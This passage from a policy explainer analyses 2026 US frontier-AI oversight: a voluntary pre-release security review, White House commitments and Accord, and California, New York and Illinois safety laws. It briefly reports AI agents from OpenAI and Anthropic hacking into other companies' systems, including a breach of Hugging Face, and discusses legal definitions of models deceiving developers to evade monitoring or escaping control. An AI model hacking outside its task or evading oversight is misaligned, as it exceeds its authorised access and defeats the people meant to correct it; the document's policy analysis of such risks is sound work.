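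Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Officials could have it from 1 September, 61 days before the public. If the developer released the model to the public without giving it to partners such as the banks first, it would be unclear which date to count back from.

Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that gave officials a model for two days would still comply with the order, though two days would hardly be enough to test it properly.

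An abandoned draft of 21 May reportedly had a 90-day review window. That would have given evaluators much more time, especially to test models on long tasks, but it would have been hard to fit with how quickly the industry releases models. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June and started to roll out its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, about ten weeks later, so a 90-day review of Astra would have had to start before GPT-5.6 was out.

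### A framework that few people have read

An official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework by its deadline, but gave no details about its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff reviewed the final version with a group of companies.

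Outsiders know about the text mainly from people who attended or heard about those meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several offices would take part in the review. Officials would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes sense because officials may learn little about the version customers receive from testing an early one.

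The framework reportedly excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The order makes no such exception. A practical argument for not restricting open models after release is that the government cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. But the same fact makes testing before release more valuable for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can still change it or switch it off if officials find a serious problem after launch.

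The White House had not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September, and it does not seem to have published it by early December.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a reviewed model. It was an obvious candidate because OpenAI had classified it as its first model with a critical level of cyber capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the administration had reviewed it before release and called the process productive. He stressed that OpenAI did not have to take part, "but we of course did it". Neither he nor the government appears to have said what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

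OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June, at the administration's request, before the framework was ready. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". That sounds more like a government veto than the process in the order, under which developers and officials choose trusted partners together.

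### Should the NSA set the standard in secret?

Critics object that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. Combining these roles is not unusual by itself. The Federal Aviation Administration writes safety rules for aircraft and decides whether each new design meets them, but it publishes its rules, and manufacturers can challenge its decisions in court. No public document contains the NSA's threshold, and under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

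The NSA may also want to use the models it judges. Part of its work is breaking into foreign computer systems, and a model that passes the cyber threshold might be very useful for that. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a related document, telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. This interest could make the NSA lenient towards a developer it wants to keep as a supplier, or eager to bring more models into the process so that it sees them first.

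On the other hand, the NSA probably knows more than any other agency about what makes a cyberattack dangerous. Several offices take part in the review, which also gives other officials a chance to object, though they all work for the same president. In a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026), five senators asked whether independent experts could help with the benchmark, and how a company could submit technical evidence or appeal. Those would be stronger checks than consultation within the administration. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, similarly calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

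Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable. If developers knew the benchmark's questions, they could train models on them, and the scores would be a poor measure of the models' abilities. Scale kept its DualChem questions private for this reason. Publishing a cyber benchmark might also reveal unrepaired software weaknesses or techniques that the NSA uses. Published results could help criminals choose which model to steal.

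None of this is a reason to keep the procedure secret. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who reviews a model, how long each stage takes, how it picks trusted partners and how a developer can contest a decision.

A coalition of 28 groups made much the same distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led it with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that there may be good reasons to withhold some parts of the framework, but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help those companies shape the rules and entrench their position.

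Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, develops the competition argument further and notes that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. The argument is strongest for a small company building a closed model. If its next model might pass the threshold, it must plan a launch without knowing what a review involves, while OpenAI has already been through one. Developers of open models lose less because the framework reportedly doesn't cover them, but they may have wanted a say in the decision to exclude them.

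### If a developer refuses, or a test goes badly

| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Companies that sign; five by May 2026 | Developers that take part, for models above a secret cyber threshold |
| What must they do? | Provide access on the agreed terms | Nothing, though they may offer access |
| Who checks? | CAISI | The NSA and other agencies |
| Who can stop them? | Nobody, under the agreements | Nobody, under the order |
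| What is the penalty? | None announced | None |
| Who can end it? | Either side | The president |

A developer that declines to take part does not violate the order. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) therefore correctly states that the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

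Refusal puts the public at risk, because officials might first see a dangerous model when everyone else does. But the Congressional Research Service expects developers that take part to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models, and warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in government systems would create an attractive target for hackers. Altman's "of course" suggests that OpenAI thought the benefits of taking part outweighed these drawbacks, or that it didn't want to find out what would happen if it refused.

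If a model does badly in a test, the order lets officials share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate". It does not require the developer to fix the model, delay the release or tell the public. Officials can ask for changes, as CAISI can under its own agreements, and a developer may well agree. Congress could make testing compulsory, but so far there are only proposals to do so.

However, the clause about licensing limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department fully lifted the restriction on 30 June.

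A developer will probably remember this when the same government asks it to change a model or delay its release. The five senators asked which laws the administration relies on when it asks a company to modify a model, including when officials suggest that refusing could lead to export controls. If officials do make such threats, a developer may have little choice but to follow their advice, even though joining the review was voluntary.

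## What have developers promised the White House?

Frontier developers have made two sets of voluntary promises to the White House: eight commitments to President Biden in July 2023, and the one-page White House Accord with President Trump in September 2026. The 2023 commitments cover more subjects and promise the public more information, but the Accord adds an outside auditor and a board committee to check the work of a company's own safety staff.

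### What companies promised in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

Companies promised to have outside experts and their own staff red-team every major new model. The tests would cover the four dangers that Biden's executive order listed three months later, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. They would also cover chemical weapons, bias and discrimination.

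On security, companies promised to restrict unreleased model weights to staff who needed access, and to run a programme to detect insider threats. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws.

The main promise on disclosure was to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its limitations, safety evaluations and the results of attacks on it. Companies could leave out details of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. Other commitments dealt with sharing information about risks, labelling AI-generated images and audio, researching social harms, and using AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

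Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* highlights that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. Pledges that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant models such as GPT-4. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Under the original test, a company well behind the frontier could have signed and had very little to do.

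The text called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". A news report reproduced in AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### How well companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers each answered all 480 questions, 30 per company, and backed every answer with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

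The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%.

Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure fits its other numbers. Three companies earned two of the three available points, and the other two can have earned only one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

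Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. They were also the only two to test for every danger on the list. Labelling AI-generated media had the highest average score, 92%, but this was inflated because companies that made no images or audio passed automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

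A company could have kept its promise and still scored low, because the study used only what companies published about themselves, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. For example, a company might guard its model weights well and say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. High scores can mislead too. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had strong commercial reasons to do that anyway. The study is good evidence of how little outsiders could confirm, but it can't show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour.

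### The Accord of September 2026

The full title of Trump's agreement is *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

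Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* adds that he circulated it among other technology leaders and that Huang helped build support. The companies therefore had a large part in writing the standard they would have to meet.

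The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign, and Apple was absent. All three companies had made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft is the most important non-signatory because it has a testing agreement with CAISI and is one of the companies Brookings expects California's law to cover.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of controls and audits:

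1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work;
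4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

If a model in training starts probing another company's network, the controls should detect it, and the internal team should make sure engineers fix the cause. The auditor should later assess whether the controls would catch a similar attempt, and the board committee should press management if they would not.

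Each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company monitored its models for hacking only during cybersecurity tests, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring worked, even though nobody monitored the rest of the training.

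The word "independent" is also undefined for the board committee. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can effectively choose the directors who would oversee him.

### What "morally binding" means in law

No court or agency can enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It is neither a statute nor an agency rule, and as signed it set no penalties or deadlines. Any signatory can stop complying, and the Accord gives nobody the power to halt a model. A company that misled customers or investors about its controls could still be sued for the false statement, though breaking the Accord is not itself illegal.

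*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Accord says only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which is much weaker than the 2023 text's call for new laws and enforcement. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said Congress would eventually need to legislate.

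### What changed in three years

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Red-teaming of major new models | Monitoring during training and deployment | Test results, if published |
| Hacking by the model itself | Tests of tool use and self-copying | Controls to prevent it | Little, unless an incident becomes public |
| Outside review | Expert red-teamers; rewards for reporting flaws | Auditor or evaluator of the controls | Reward schemes; the auditor's name, if published |
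| Board oversight | None | Independent committee | Its existence, if announced |
| Security of model weights | Restricted access; insider-threat programme | No specific pledge | Very little |
| Public reports | One for each significant new model | None | Whether the report exists and what it covers |
| Sharing information | Among companies and with governments | Meetings to set standards | Membership of a forum; published standards |
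| AI-generated media | Watermarks or records of origin | None | The images and audio |
| Bias, privacy and children | Research and protective measures | None | Published research and policies |

The Accord's most useful addition to the 2023 commitments is the explicit promise to monitor models during training. The earlier commitments focused on testing models for release, which made sense when the main worry was what customers would do with them. By the time of the Accord, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. A company needs to catch such behaviour whether or not it releases the model.

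The Accord's most serious omission is a public report. An auditor reports to the company and its board, so the public might never learn that an audit found a problem. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments because companies had published documents to assess. If they tried to score the Accord, they could probably confirm that a company had an auditor and a committee, but not whether either was effective.

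The Accord did not cancel the 2023 commitments, and Wang and colleagues note that revoking Biden's executive order did not either. Five of the Accord's six signatories made both sets of promises. The sixth, xAI, signed only the Accord, so it never promised the White House a public report. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, so a company might now argue that California's law has replaced some of them.

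The study recommended that future commitments be more precise, fit the companies making them, and let the public verify them. The Accord fits its companies better than the earlier commitments did, since it concentrates on those that train or deploy frontier models, although Nvidia mostly sells chips. It is no more precise, because it doesn't define the "robust" controls it calls for, and it is harder for the public to verify.

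Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the promise to meet and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, since the law generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrain competition. Plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### A task force without new rules

On 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to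 Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. Within 120 days of adopting it, by 12 February 2027, the Force must give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

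*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a second report that the Force agreed to commission from the president's science advisers, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It also cites a White House account that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

New rules could still follow. One question in the charter is reportedly whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Michael is already building a system to receive such reports, and the Force's leaders have warned companies not to delay them. The Force has no regulatory power of its own, but it can recommend a rule to the president, or its members can use the powers of the agencies they run.

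Clayton expects oversight to develop through dialogue, and points to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The comparison is a little generous, since banks talk candidly to the Federal Reserve partly because its examiners can demand their records and penalise them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a similar point, saying that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

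### The first deadlines

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also run a working group on the Accord. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that members of the Force met the six signatories on 3 December and set some dates.

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
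| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027, as an aim | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

These deadlines make it easier to check whether companies are following the Accord, for example by confirming that each has an auditor on 31 December. The deadlines are still voluntary, and the statement announced no penalty for missing one.

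The timetable also allows a company to hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. Its board committee could then meet on the day the standards are due, before the auditor has had time to test anything against them. The first board reviews will therefore probably show whether companies have set up the four layers, but provide much less evidence of whether the layers work.

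### Anthropic's promise to pause

No company has yet faced a case where keeping a promise to the White House would mean losing its place at the frontier, but Anthropic has faced one over a promise it made to the public. Anthropic had pledged in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

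Anthropic's reason was competition, which is partly persuasive. If Anthropic stopped while an equally advanced rival continued, that less careful developer might build a similarly dangerous model at about the same time. Anthropic would also have less money and influence to promote safety.

But a company with a long lead can pause without losing its place, so it hardly needs a pledge to do so. The pledge mattered most when rivals were close behind, which is the case where Anthropic gave it up. A significant lead may be rare, since leading developers often release comparable models within months of each other.

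Anthropic had the second-highest score in the study of the 2023 commitments. Its change of policy suggests that even a fairly conscientious developer will keep a promise to publish a report more readily than one that would mean falling behind competitors. No official had to approve the change, and California's SB 53 doesn't seem to have hindered it, because developers write their own frameworks.

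A promise is easier to keep when rivals make it together, because a company that spends money on safety knows its competitors are too. The Accord has this advantage over Anthropic's pledge, although Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer are not part of it. The Accord also requires much less than the pledge. Companies must fix the problems they find, but none of the four layers requires them to stop training or delay a release while they do so.

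### Are voluntary promises worth having?

The best argument for voluntary promises is speed. Seven companies could start work on their commitments immediately in July 2023, while the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed 14 months later never took effect. The promises also outlasted the executive order.

The commitments are also flexible. Wang and colleagues point out that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, follow the same approach across countries, and aim at something other than minimising their legal risk. This flexibility is useful for audits of frontier models because nobody has settled how to do them well, and a law that fixed one method now might require the wrong tests for years.

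However, a company that faces no penalty for breaking a promise may keep only the easy parts. The same study warns that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Legislators may then feel less urgency to act.

Companies choose their own auditors, which makes this worse because an auditor that reports too many faults may lose the client. Financial auditors face the same pressure, but after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to inspect and discipline them. Nobody does this for AI auditors under the Accord. Some states are starting to regulate AI audits, but the White House has left the matter to the companies.

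On balance, voluntary promises are a good way to find out which rules would work, but they can't replace rules well when safety is expensive. Outsiders would learn more from them if companies had to show their results. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, each signatory publish a report on what it did to fulfil it. A report on the Accord would be due on 29 March 2027, but the White House does not appear to have asked for one.

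## What do state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois each have a law requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and each state can fine those that don't. Most of the wording of the New York and Illinois laws comes from California's SB 53. SB 53 is a much milder successor to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024.

### SB 1047, the bill that failed

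State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry on the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Neither test depended on the developer's revenue.

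The duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against sophisticated attackers, write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and put senior staff in charge of making sure employees followed it. The developer also had to be capable of a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and switching off every copy and modified version of the model under its control. It had to specify in the protocol when it would do this, taking into account the disruption that a sudden shutdown would cause, for example to power companies that had come to rely on the model.

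Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to keep records of its tests that were detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. If there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for much beyond training and testing.

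This ban was the most important part of the bill because it set a safety standard that a court could enforce. Developers did not need official approval before a release, but a developer that got the decision wrong could have to defend it in court.

The bill would also have required developers, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted report, and make the full version available to the state Attorney General. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the compute thresholds.

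The Attorney General could have sued for damages, punitive damages or a court order to stop a violation. If a violation hurt someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

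Under these provisions, a developer would have been liable only if the Attorney General proved a violation, and many of the duties required no more than "reasonable care". To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models.

### The veto and the reply

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would impose strict rules on a large model doing something basic but none on a small one making critical decisions in a risky setting.

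Wiener replied that the industry's voluntary commitments were unenforceable, and that the veto left companies that were building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Newsom was right that a model's size is only a rough guide to its danger. But a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and takes no more account of how customers use a model. His objection to SB 1047's coverage therefore can't explain why he vetoed that bill and signed SB 53. The two bills differ much more in what they require of developers, and SB 53 requires far less.

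His point about use is also weaker for catastrophic risks than for everyday ones. It makes sense to regulate a hiring tool according to how employers use it. But a general-purpose model that can help design a biological weapon has that ability even if nearly all its customers use it to write emails, and the developer is best placed to discover that ability before release.

### What SB 53 requires

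Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to developers above the 10^26 threshold and reserves its heavier duties for "large" developers, those with over $500 million in revenue the year before.

The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

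A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

Under SB 53, a developer decides what its framework promises, but must then keep those promises. Suppose a company writes that it will release a model only after two outside teams have failed to break its safeguards. If it releases a model after only one team has tried, it violates the law. If it had instead written that it "considers outside testing where appropriate", the framework would be hard to violate. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

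Publication limits this somewhat, because journalists and rival companies can see which developers have promised little. A developer can still drop a promise, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

**Reports on new models.** By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers can publish the report on the day of the release, so people outside the company may not have time to object beforehand.

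**Internal use.** These reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to someone else. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries matter because a model that can evade control may be dangerous before it is released.

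**Critical safety incidents.** Every frontier developer must report four kinds of event to the same office:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

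The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. The 24-hour warning about an imminent danger can go to any suitable authority, such as the police.

The definition is narrow. If spies stole a leading model's weights without causing death or injury, the theft would not meet the first test, although officials would surely want to know about it. Under SB 1047, a theft of weights would have been reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The requirement of death or injury also affects whether SB 53 covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

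**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not punish or silence employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a punishment such as being fired, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

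These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would have protected all employees and some contractors and unpaid advisers.

**Penalties.** The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty does not apply to them.

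### What California gave up

The most important difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is that the California Legislature dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. SB 53 also has no duties that must be met before training starts, no required shutdown capability, no audits, no checks on cloud customers and no Board of Frontier Models. The Attorney General can't use it to sue for damages caused by a model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's analysis, understates these differences by calling SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53.

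Under SB 53, a developer could legally publish a report showing that its new model gives substantial help with biological weapons and release the model the same day, as long as its framework allowed this and its statements were true.

Starting with disclosure is defensible. Nobody had agreed on how to measure an "unreasonable" risk from a frontier model, so under SB 1047 a judge might have had to decide after a disaster whether the risk had been unreasonable, with few standards to go by. Legislators can later base a standard on published frameworks and test results. But SB 53 gives the state no remedy if a company is open about a danger and accepts it.

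### New York: faster reports and a standing office

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it on 19 December. She had negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with text that closely follows California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

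The New York State Senate's amendment, *S. 8828*, uses California's definitions of frontier developers, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. A framework must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" the same ten topics as in California, which requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording may make a vague framework harder to defend.

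New York also gives developers less time to report a critical safety incident. They must do so within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition stops a company from delaying its report by prolonging its investigation.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will have a new office to receive the reports. The office can also write rules, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the Act does, such as further information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule, but only the legislature can add to developers' duties. The New York office is the most important difference between the two laws because it can respond to a new problem without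 a new statute.

Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, and sooner if the details change. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Large developers also share the cost of running the office.

The Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement falls short of licensing because the office has no power to refuse a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A large developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. For other violations, the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that, also only from large developers.

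MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final Act has lower fines than earlier drafts and omits their outside audit and whistleblower protections.

### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

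Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. The delay to the framework will make little difference, because California and New York will already require one.

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as under the White House Accord, but the law sets conditions. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings, and the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. The developer must show the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can insist that auditors read them on its premises and take no notes.

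The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The Accord doesn't require publication, so the Illinois reports will be the public's first regular evidence of whether developers follow their own frameworks.

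As under the Accord, however, the auditor measures a company largely against the company's own rules, so a company with a lax framework can pass with a dangerous model. State officials may not learn much more than the public, because the Act gives them access to the auditor's report "with redactions". SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General see the unredacted report.

The rest of the Act combines New York's 72-hour deadline, registration, fees, and scale of fines with whistleblower protections much like California's. Failing to have an audit carries a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

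| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
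| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to halt a model | None | None | None |

Connecticut's narrower law deals with internal channels for reporting risks and with protecting whistleblowers, according to Tam.

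The three state laws are closer to a de facto national standard, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), than to the emerging patchwork that Levi and colleagues see. Their definitions are nearly identical, and a developer can write one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. The remaining differences are mostly administrative, such as separate filings and fees.

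All three laws also let developers meet some or all of their duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if one exists. California and New York allow this only for incident reports. Illinois would accept a federal rule in place of its whole Act, but only if the rule required comparable audits. Whether the federal government can override these laws without the states' agreement is a separate question.

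### Who checks the auditors?

Illinois requires auditors to be competent but does not set up a body to certify them. California has started to set one up, although it doesn't require frontier developers to be audited. Governor Newsom signed two bills on the subject on 9 September 2026.

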